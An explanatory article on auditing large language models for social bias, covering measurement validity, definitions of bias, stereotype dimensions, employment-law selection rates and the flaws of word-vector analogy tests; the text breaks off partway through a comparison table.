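# Auditing large language models for social bias: what analogies, probing classifiers and human review can show

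## What an audit for social bias examines

An audit for social bias is a planned examination of a language model, or of a product that runs on one, that reports how it treats or portrays social groups. Social bias is a systematic difference in that treatment or portrayal that someone has reason to object to, so an auditor has to say which difference is objectionable and why. Many auditors look for stereotypes, which are generalised beliefs that link a group to a trait, role or behaviour, such as the belief that old people cannot learn to use computers. Auditors may work for the company whose model they examine or come from outside it. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) use "audit" only for a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence, weighing it and reporting the result. They insist on independence because a company's own auditors,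 despite having the most access to the system, are at the greatest risk of colluding with the people they examine. Outside auditors have much less access, but the risk of collusion is lower.

Biased output can do harm in two ways. Representational harm comes from how a text portrays a group, even if nobody loses a job or a loan because of it. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, a study from the AI security firm Enkrypt AI, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" and a list of Indian castes and communities to choose from. When the models answered, they almost always picked the group that the stereotype predicts, in this case the Brahmins, the priestly caste at the top of the traditional order. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes jobs, loans, care or other goods unfairly. *Language Models Embody and Amplify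 Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several models the same content in Standard American English and in African American English. The models more often matched speakers of African American English with low-status jobs, and more often convicted them and sentenced them to death. No employer or court acted on those answers, so the experiment shows only a tendency that could cause allocational harm.

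*StereoTales* (2026) found between 20 and 45 harmful associations per model in open-ended text, alongside about 200 harmless ones. Models from different companies largely shared the same associations, which suggests that these come from something common to how the models learn.

### How a model turns text into a next word

A language model computes a probability for each word that might come next in a text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A stack of layers then recalculates the lists in turn, using the surrounding text. The list that one layer computes for a token is called a hidden state.

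At the last layer the model compares the hidden state with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives each token a raw score. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) sets out the step from scores to probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here x is the text so far, f(x) is the final hidden state, g(y) is the stored list for token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with a hidden state of two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, and four possible next steps for a customer-service program. The raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which the formula turns into probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves chance, so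 the same question can produce different replies, and an auditor who asks it once sees only one of them.

Models learn their probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model which often meets sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with men. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed this process through more than 780 saved copies of open models. They compared the probabilities of paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". In OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, the preference for the stereotyped version rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent or so of pretraining, then stayed roughly level. The preference was also stronger where the stereotyped version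 used words that often appear together in the training text. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to the biggest commercial models is an extrapolation.

After pretraining, developers train a model on instructions with good answers, and then on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. This second stage, called preference alignment, teaches the model what not to say. The model can learn to refuse or soften a stereotyped statement while the underlying association remains. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Meta's open model Llama 3 70B before and after such training. When prompts asked outright how far the model agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet", the share of biased answers fell from 49.6 to 8.13 per cent. When prompts only asked the model to pair the words, the biased share rose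 from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where 50 would be chance. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible result from inside another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The units that the paper links to bias stayed in almost the same layers across eight stages of the model's later training.

Current models can be biased in what they state as well as in what they associate. When Kumar and colleagues asked seven models to choose between groups for a position or a resource, the models refused 16.1 per cent of the time, but 98 per cent of the answers they gave followed the stereotype. On sentence completion, a less obvious test, the models refused less often (9.7 per cent), and a smaller share of their answers (81.5 per cent) followed the stereotype.

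### Three kinds of evidence and the access each needs

Most audits rely on giving a model test prompts and scoring its replies. This requires only a public interface. The auditor sees what a user would see, but only for the prompts included in the audit.

Patterns in hidden states are harder to examine because the auditor needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With the weights, an auditor can record hidden states while the model reads a text, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as gender from them. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples, and notes that competition is making companies more secretive about other models. For closed models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide how much access outsiders get, and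 that it is often limited to the interface. Marin-Llobet and colleagues complain that other safety evaluators have begun to get deeper access while bias researchers have not. Much of what outsiders know about bias in hidden states therefore comes from open models and may not apply to closed ones.

The names for levels of access vary. "Black-box" nearly always means access to inputs and outputs alone, but "grey-box" has more than one meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it for partial access to a model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a product's logs and instructions without the weights. It is therefore better for an auditor to list what was available.

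The third kind of evidence is people's judgements. To collect them, the auditor has to recruit participants, obtain their informed consent and, at a university, usually work with an ethics board. People can search for failures that prepared prompts would miss, and they can judge whether a reply demeans anyone, a question with no answer key. Jurafsky and Martin suggest using raters from a range of backgrounds to judge abusive language. An audit is human-in-the-loop when people write, steer, check or judge part of what otherwise runs automatically. Because human rating is slow, costly and sometimes distressing, many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, and compare a sample of its scores with human ones. One hazard is that the judge may also be one of the models under test, as GPT-5.4-mini was when Kumar and colleagues used it to judge three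 of their seven tasks.

### Scores, models and products

A benchmark is a fixed task and scoring rule that together stand for something more abstract. The well-known Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), for example, asks multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups, and the right answer is often that the text gives no way to tell. A model's score on BBQ is one piece of evidence that an audit can use. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an auditor as weighing several sorts of evidence, including logs, documents and test results, against a specific claim, a stated scope and criteria for deciding whether the claim holds. That paper is about robustness, but the distinction between a benchmark and an audit matters at least as much for bias, where scores can vary widely with the choice of task. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, all of GPT-5.4-mini's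 answers about who should get a position or resource followed the stereotype, but only 57.4 per cent of its sentence completions did, which is close to an even split.

What the auditor tests also matters. In 2023, when GPT-3 and PaLM were the standard examples of large models, Mökander and colleagues proposed three layers of audits. Governance audits would examine the company that builds a model, model audits would examine the model before release, and application audits would examine the products that other firms build on it. They assigned discrimination mainly to application audits, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and differs between jurisdictions. Application audits also need the least access, often only the ability to send inputs and read outputs.

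A deployed product may now add standing instructions that the user never sees, documents from which it retrieves passages, and tools that the model can use. A single setting can also change an audit's result. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, scored models' word associations on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and 1 a perfect match with the stereotype. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.589 when it answered directly and 0.181 when it reasoned in writing first. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little, from 0.519 to 0.491. The maker of a product often chooses this setting, so auditing the model with reasoning off could give badly misleading results for a product that has it on.

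Model audits are still useful when products are audited too. If Yahia and colleagues are right that bias forms early in pretraining, a firm that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model cannot change the training that caused the bias. It can only add filters and instructions, and everyone else who builds on the model has to do the same.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a school wants to know how good its pupils are at mathematics. Teachers cannot observe this ability directly, so they set an exam. The ability is the construct, the abstract quality that the exam is meant to measure. In a bias audit, the construct might be gender stereotyping. An exam is reliable if a pupil who sits it twice in one week gets nearly the same mark. It has construct validity to the degree that the marks reflect mathematical ability. A reliable exam can have low construct validity. For example,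 an exam full of long, wordy problems may produce very steady marks but mostly measure reading.

Teachers can check for that by comparing marks. If the exam measures mathematics, its marks should agree with those from other mathematics exams, which is convergent validity. They should agree less with marks in reading or history, which is discriminant validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the simplest mathematical form of the idea:

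x = Lf + e

The observed scores are x, the hidden constructs are f, and the errors are e. The table L shows how strongly each test depends on each construct. Two tests of the same construct should both clearly depend on it, and a test of something else should depend on it less.

Kearns also warns that this method is awkward to use with language models. Larger models do better on almost everything, so scores on tests of quite different abilities are correlated. In one earlier analysis of 29 models, the average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. If model size also affects scores on bias tests, two such tests could agree for that reason alone.

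The experiment on Llama 3 shows how much these checks can change the interpretation of a result. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the biased share of pairings dropped from 91.4 to 38.5 per cent. When they marked the words as colours, it was 93.6 per cent. The original result was therefore close to the one for colours and far from the one for names, which also test for racial bias. Sun and colleagues infer that the trained model processes "black" as a colour, so any training to avoid racial stereotypes has no effect on its answers. The percentages fit this explanation, but a sceptic could argue that they fit equally well if the prompts measure associations with a colour, in which case any claim about race needs other evidence.

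Such checks are often missing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4 per cent came with some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

An auditor first decides which difference between groups counts as bias and who has reason to object to it, then chooses the model or product to test and decides what result would support a finding. The auditor next chooses the test prompts, how many to use and how often to repeat them. An auditor with access to the weights can also examine hidden states and check whether patterns in them affect the replies. Human reviewers then look for failures that the prompts missed and judge the doubtful cases. Finally, the auditor compares the results with behaviour in real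 use and states the finding.

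## Deciding what counts as bias before measuring it

The definition of bias can determine an audit's result. Suppose 90% of a country's nurses are women, and so are 90% of the nurses in a model's fiction. An auditor who expects equal numbers of men and women will report a large bias, while one who expects fiction to match the workforce will report none. An auditor who wants to know whether the model repeats popular beliefs about nurses will first need a survey of what people believe.

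### One set of stories, three reference points

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, published figures that allow all three comparisons. Without mentioning gender, they asked ten models from 2024 and early 2025 for the opening of a story whose main character had a full name and a given occupation. They started 75 fresh conversations for each of 106 occupations, which produced 7,950 stories per model. Software inferred each character's gender from the name and was right in 98.77 per cent of the 3,000 stories the researchers labelled by hand.

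They used US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the actual workforce, and a 2003 study for beliefs, in which people rated occupations from 1 (entirely female) to 7 (entirely male). They turned each rating into a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so a rating of 4 became 50 per cent male.

If the standard is equal shares of men and women, the models wrote far too many women. Women made up from about 65 to more than 80 per cent of main characters, depending on the model. At least 80 per cent of characters were women in 35 occupations, but men reached that share in only 5. Neither the workforce nor people's beliefs about it explain this, since the median occupation is 47.3 per cent male in the labour statistics and 56.5 per cent male in people's estimates.

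The results change if the auditor ignores the overall share of women and looks at how the occupations rank from most male to most female. Chen and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of occupations in the same order. It is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair, 0 when they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the results for four of the ten models.

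| Model | Men's share minus labour statistics (points) | Men's share minus beliefs (points) | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −17.2 | −22.6 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −19.0 | −24.4 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | −22.9 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −19.5 | −24.9 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

All ten models followed the order of people's beliefs more closely than the order in the labour statistics. If no occupations tie, Gemma's 0.72 means its order matched people's beliefs on about 86 per cent of pairs of occupations, compared with about 81 per cent for the labour statistics. So a model can put women into most jobs and still put the fewest women into jobs people think of as men's.

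This second finding is weaker than the first. The gap between the two taus is only 0.03 for GPT-4o and never exceeds 0.12, and Chen and colleagues do not test whether gaps of that size could arise by chance. The labour statistics are also coarser than the belief study, putting writers and authors in one category while the belief study rated them separately. This could lower a model's agreement with the workforce figures for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

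Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from the training that developers apply after pretraining. They point to GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, which gave 82.0 per cent of its stories a male main character. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text, so comparing one recent model before and after that training would be a better test.

The right reference point depends on what the text is for. A publisher of schoolbooks might reasonably want equal shares, while a firm that generates imaginary survey respondents needs them to resemble the population. A researcher who studies stereotyping needs the belief ratings, because neither equal shares nor population figures show what people think.

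An auditor can also compare groups with one another, without an outside reference. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to invent profiles of people, including their politics. GPT-4o mini made nearly everyone liberal, whatever ethnicity the person's name suggested. Comparing ethnic groups therefore reveals almost no bias, even though the profiles are far more liberal than the American population. Command R+ had the opposite problem, making 70 per cent of men conservative but only 18 per cent of women. The researchers recommend comparing groups both with one another and with real-world figures, partly because those figures can reflect past unfairness, and a model that matched them perfectly would perpetuate it.

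### Studies that leave bias undefined

Researchers have often measured bias without saying what they counted as bias. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) collected every paper they could find on social bias in language systems, 146 in all, and compared each paper's reasons for studying bias with what it measured. Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a reason, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Twenty-three gave a vague reason or none. In 32 per cent of the papers, they found no apparent moral concern, and often a concern with accuracy instead.

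The same label also covered quite different behaviour. Researchers had used "racial bias" for word vectors that place African American names near unpleasant words, sentiment software whose scores change with the names in a sentence, and filters that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. Such filters disadvantage Black people as authors, whereas the word vectors concern how text portrays them. A reduction in one of these biases is weak evidence of a reduction in the other.

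Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to treat representational harm as serious in itself. Sixteen per cent of the papers they reviewed named both an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant one, typically unfair filtering of CVs. Many of these used the distant harm to justify the study but did not measure it.

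The survey predates chat models, but the habit has continued. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks available by July 2024. More than half scored associations, such as the jobs a model gives to "the woman" and "the man", without specifying whether the answers should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. Wang, Phan and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding places to investigate, but too vague to show on their own that a model is unfair.

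In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and other colleagues applied the criticism to individual test items. They examined what each pair of contrasting sentences in four benchmarks could measure. They found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they were measuring, and listed the resulting ambiguities and unstated assumptions.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two of the best-known benchmarks for measuring stereotyping. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, identify a problem with the design of both: the developers gave a broad definition of a stereotype and relied on online workers to apply it. The workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation still counts as a stereotype, and they may have disagreed.

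Flattering generalisations are also hard to classify. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Asians are good at math", which some readers would call a harmful stereotype and others a neutral or positive remark. The same survey notes that StereoSet has many more items for some kinds of group than for others. A developer could therefore improve a model's total score without changing how it treats religion or gender, which have fewer items.

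### From an idea to a number

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, trace many unfair results to a gap between the construct a system is meant to measure and what it actually measures. They describe software that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted which patients would cost the most. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black. The selection would have been unfair even if the software had predicted costs perfectly.

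Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. Two researchers who propose rival formulas for fairness may be disagreeing about values, even if the dispute looks mathematical, and better statistics cannot settle that disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate the values openly, because the people a system affects can join that debate more easily than one about formulas.

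Wallach and colleagues turn this into a procedure with four levels. It starts with a background concept, everything people might mean by a term. Researchers narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the term to something observable. They then build measuring instruments, such as instructions for raters or a scoring program, and apply them to get measurements.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". The researchers might restrict it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to text that dehumanises or offends them or threatens their sense of security or dignity. This is still too vague to count, so they look to linguistics and psychology for recognisable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases. The systematised concept is the number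 of times these patterns occur in a reply. The instruments would include a guide for raters, with examples and counterexamples, and a rule for adding up the counts.

Each step between levels needs its own check. The researchers can test whether the definition suits the concept by showing it to members of the groups. People with disabilities might point out that it leaves out a common way of demeaning them, calling them "inspirational". An outsider can test whether the instruments suit the definition by going through the guide and the code, and might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total.

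The measurements need checking too. If the scores closely track those for general hostility, the instruments may be measuring rudeness unrelated to the three groups. Wallach and colleagues also consider what happens when someone acts on the scores. A company that blocked every high-scoring reply might prevent disabled users from getting help writing about their own lives.

Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets a disability organisation, for example, dispute a list of patterns without reading any code. It also takes extra work at the start, and Wallach and colleagues admit that getting the field to adopt the procedure will take a lot of effort. They offer no experiment showing that audits designed this way predict harm better. They base their case on the procedure's decades of use in the social sciences and on the faults that they and others have found in benchmarks built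 without it.

Whether an audit finds bias can depend on which behaviours its definition covers. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) compares two experiments on gender and occupation. In one, models consistently paired men's names with jobs such as surgeon and women's names with jobs such as nurse. In the other, a model gave equally good CVs equivalent scores whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Both results can be correct, because associating words and scoring CVs are different behaviours. Other researchers have found that scores on different bias tests often don't correlate.

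Morehouse and colleagues advise choosing a test as specific as the question. In a study they cite, participants' automatic attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted their reactions to a case of workplace discrimination over hair better than their general attitudes to Black people did. By the same reasoning, an auditor of a recruitment tool would learn more from a test with CVs than from one with word pairs.

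### What a stereotype contains

Auditors can draw on decades of psychological research into stereotypes when they define bias. The stereotype content model describes beliefs about a group along two dimensions. Warmth covers friendliness and honesty, and competence covers ability and assertiveness. A group can score high on one and low on the other. For example, the stereotype of rich people in America is that they are competent but cold. Surveys have linked being seen as low in both to contempt, harassment and neglect.

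In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people and three models then in wide use (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 7B) the same kinds of questions about seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. One task was to rate, from 1 to 5, how well words such as "friendly" or "capable" fitted society's view of each group.

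The models rated the groups more favorably than people did, with average ratings between 3 and 4, compared with 2 to 4 for people. But the models ranked the groups in a similar order, with a strong correlation for competence and a moderate one for warmth. People, GPT and Llama all rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence. Gemini differed most from the others. An auditor who defines bias as negativity would therefore judge the models less biased than the public, while one who defines it as ranking groups in the usual order would find similar bias in both.

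The wording of the questions limits what these ratings show. Ostrow and Lopez asked how society sees each group, so a model that gave nonbinary people a low rating might have been reporting a prejudice accurately, which is a useful ability. Their second experiment avoids this problem by asking the models to write about the groups. The models again portrayed bisexual and nonbinary people more negatively, and emphasized the hardships in their lives.

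Ratings on a scale also don't show how much of a stereotype concerns each dimension, such as warmth or competence. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and similarly competent, but when they describe the two in their own words, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, distinguish a stereotype's direction, which is whether the rating is high or low, from its representativeness, which is the share of the stereotype that concerns a given dimension, regardless of whether the words are flattering.

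They found the same separation between direction and representativeness in models. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, associated Christians and Hindus with almost equally warm traits, but a larger share of its words about Christians concerned warmth. Across all the groups, direction explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6 per cent for competence. When surnames replaced group labels, the figures rose to 37 and 27 per cent, so the two properties are more closely related in that kind of test. Even then, an auditor who scored only direction would miss most of the variation in representativeness.

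An audit that measures only warmth and competence will miss much of the stereotype content in a model's answers. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolas and Caliskan asked three models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories. Words about warmth and competence made up about 54 per cent of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63 per cent of those from Llama 3. A longer list of dimensions accounted for between 88 and 94 per cent. The published version, *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (2025), added ChatGPT 4.5 and has a final list of 14 dimensions. Four are components of warmth (sociability and morality) and competence (ability and assertiveness). The other ten are status, beliefs, emotion, appearance, health, family, occupation, geography, deviance and links to other social categories.

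The number 14 is partly a matter of judgement, and other researchers could group the words differently. When Nicolas and Caliskan had a program sort ChatGPT's words into clusters for the 2024 version, most statistical criteria favoured either 2 clusters or 59. They chose 59 to keep the detail, then found the clusters largely matched dictionaries from research on people.

The extra dimensions still matter to an auditor because an average can hide them. ChatGPT's associations were positive overall, but when it mentioned a group's health, it mostly described poor health. An audit that measured only positive and negative language could pass a chatbot that regularly describes some groups as sick or foreign.

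### Whether group identity should change the answer

Many bias tests require the answer to stay the same when the auditor changes only the group in a prompt. There is a good case for this rule in lending and hiring, where American federal law generally forbids decisions based on race or sex. An applicant who is denied a loan because of their name has an obvious complaint. The rule is also easy to apply to thousands of prompts, and the auditor doesn't have to settle which historical wrongs deserve a remedy.

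Wang, Phan and colleagues object that researchers apply the rule of treating groups the same to nearly everything. A model that ignored group differences could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed. On one of these, DiscrimEval, a model should be equally willing to approve a date with a person of any age or gender. Ignoring differences can also lead to factual errors. Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis, and Claude replied that the US military's fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

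To measure the missing ability, they wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question concerns a clothes shop whose staff may not wear anything on their heads, and asks which item the shop might refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the baseball cap, because American employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice, and that covers the hijab. Each model gets two scores:

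difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

The first formula uses only questions where the groups differ. A is the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong one, and C the number of times it says there is no difference. D and E are the numbers of times it picks one group or the other when it should have treated them alike. Suppose a model picks the right group in 700 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 300 of 1,000 questions where they should be treated alike. Both scores are then 0.70. A model that picked a group on every question, and the right one whenever the groups differed, would score 1.0 on difference awareness but only 0.50 on contextual awareness.

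Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B had near-perfect scores of at least 0.95 on BBQ and DiscrimEval, but they seldom passed 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias, a common remedy, usually made difference awareness worse. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said that women were over-represented in an occupation would say that neither sex was. Telling models to notice differences made them distinguish between groups that they should have treated alike.

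These results are most convincing for the four sets of factual questions, on subjects such as employment law and the make-up of occupations. The other four sets depend on values. In one, the model must choose whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts, and the answer key favours Black Americans. An opponent of affirmative action would reject the key and so would not see a low score as a fault in the model. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that users may disagree with their values. They suggest that users choose the sets that suit their purpose, and generally advise against averaging scores across sets.

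A supporter of equal treatment can accept much of their evidence. A model can know that the law protects wearing a hijab and still treat Muslim users the same as everyone else. The harder disagreement is about treatment itself, for example whether a content filter should respond more severely to an insult against a group that has long suffered such insults. Both positions have serious defenders. An auditor who tests a filter with counterfactual pairs has already sided with equal treatment, and should state that in the audit.

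### Selection rates in law

Employment law defines bias by comparing outcomes. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get through a stage of hiring. Under the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies set out in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer's software passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, which counts as evidence of adverse impact. It does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer can still try to show that the software's test is necessary for the job.

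This definition can conflict with the rule that changing the group should not change the answer. A hiring tool might mark down every applicant with a two-year gap in employment. It would give identical scores to two CVs that differ only in having a man's or a woman's name, so a test with counterfactual pairs would find no difference. But if more women than men have taken time out to raise children, the tool would select a smaller share of women, and a comparison of selection rates would show this. The ratio of selection rates is also unreliable with small numbers. If an employer selects three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

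New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, uses the same arithmetic. It requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing one well below 0.8. It also doesn't cover how a tool portrays people, so a tool with balanced selection rates could still write demeaning summaries of some candidates.

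On 8 December 2026 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted two to one to withdraw the guidelines' standards for selecting staff, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Law360 had earlier reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The vote changed neither the underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, nor New York's law. Employers can still be liable under Title VII for disparate impact, which means harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral.

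*US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement...* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on the same day the commission stopped requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the demographic make-up of their workforces. The agency will have less routine data for checking whether a firm's workforce changes after the firm adopts a screening tool. Auditors can still calculate selection rates, but those who treat 0.8 as the threshold for a finding can no longer cite the federal guidelines as current policy and will have to justify the number themselves.

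## Analogies in word vectors: how the best-known test misled

The best-known test for bias is the question "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?", which a computer once answered with "homemaker". The test is older than chat models and works on word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, which software learns from the words that appear near it in text. Unlike a hidden state, it is the same in every sentence. Researchers still cite the homemaker answer as evidence that word vectors contain stereotypes, including in *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of gender in the language model BERT. But the answer depended heavily on a rule in the software that excluded "computer programmer" as a reply.

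### The arithmetic of an analogy

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced the test in 2013 to check whether word vectors capture relations between words. To complete "a is to b as c is to ?", a program calculates a target:

target = b − a + c

It then compares the target with the vector of every word in the vocabulary and returns the word with the highest cosine, leaving out a, b and c. The cosine measures how nearly two vectors point the same way:

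cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the standard example of a successful analogy, king − man + woman is close to queen.

Suppose a vocabulary has only four words, each with a vector of three numbers. For "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", the target vector is doctor − man + woman, which is (0.05 − 0.2 − 0.2, 1 − 0 + 0, 0.3 − 1 + 1), or (−0.35, 1, 0.3).

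| Word | Vector | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | (0.05, 1, 0.3) | 0.93 |
| nurse | (−0.3, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.89 |
| woman | (−0.2, 0, 1) | 0.33 |
| man | (0.2, 0, 1) | 0.20 |

The best answer is "doctor", but the standard program excludes the three words in the question, so it returns "nurse", the only word left. With a real vocabulary, "nurse" would have to score higher than thousands of other words, but the program would still exclude "doctor".

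A little algebra shows what the score contains. For any candidate word x,

x · (b − a + c) = x · b + (x · c − x · a)

In the example, the closeness of "nurse" to "doctor", x · b, is 0.895. The part in brackets, which is how much closer "nurse" is to "woman" than to "man", is 0.12. So only about 12 per cent of the total relates to gender. Real vectors have a similar imbalance. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split up the scores for 40 kinds of relation, such as countries and their capitals, and found that the closeness of the two words in a pair contributed much more than the relation under test.

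### How Bolukbasi and colleagues found their pairs

The homemaker analogy comes from the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). They studied a public set of vectors that Google's word2vec software had learned from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word or phrase. Most of their evidence about analogies came from a different method, in which a program started with only "she" and "he" and looked for other pairs with a similar difference. It scored each pair of words x and y as follows:

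score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The distance limit keeps the two words related. Without it, the best partner for almost any word was "her", because "her" is so feminine. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled all the vectors to length 1, so the squared distance between two words is 2 − 2cos(x, y). A distance of at most 1 therefore means a cosine of at least 0.5.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" reports a search of 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases that kept the 150 best pairs. Ten American crowd workers then judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. By the paper's count, at least five workers rated 72 pairs as appropriate, such as queen–king and sister–brother, and at least five rated 29 as stereotyped. All ten called midwife–doctor a stereotype, and nine said the same of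 sewing–carpentry. A pair could count as both: hairdresser–barber got six votes as appropriate and five as a stereotype.

The count of 29 seems to use a stricter cutoff than the paper states. In the appendix, which lists the votes for every pair, 38 pairs have five or more votes as stereotypes and 29 have six or more. The instructions may also have influenced the workers, because the example given of a stereotype, "doctor : man :: nurse : woman", is very close to several of the pairs. Workers also did not have to identify any harm to call a pair a stereotype, and six of them voted for cupcakes–pizzas.

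Still, these 150 pairs are better evidence than the analogy in the title. A program proposed them, and readers can see all the votes, including those for the many unremarkable pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues also altered the vectors to remove gender from words that are not gendered by definition, then repeated the search. The share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19 to 6 per cent, which suggests that gender in the original vectors helped produce the stereotypes.

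### The answer the software ruled out

In *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot changed the standard software so that it could return words from the question. With the same Google News vectors, the changed software no longer gave the famous answers.

| Question | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
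| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

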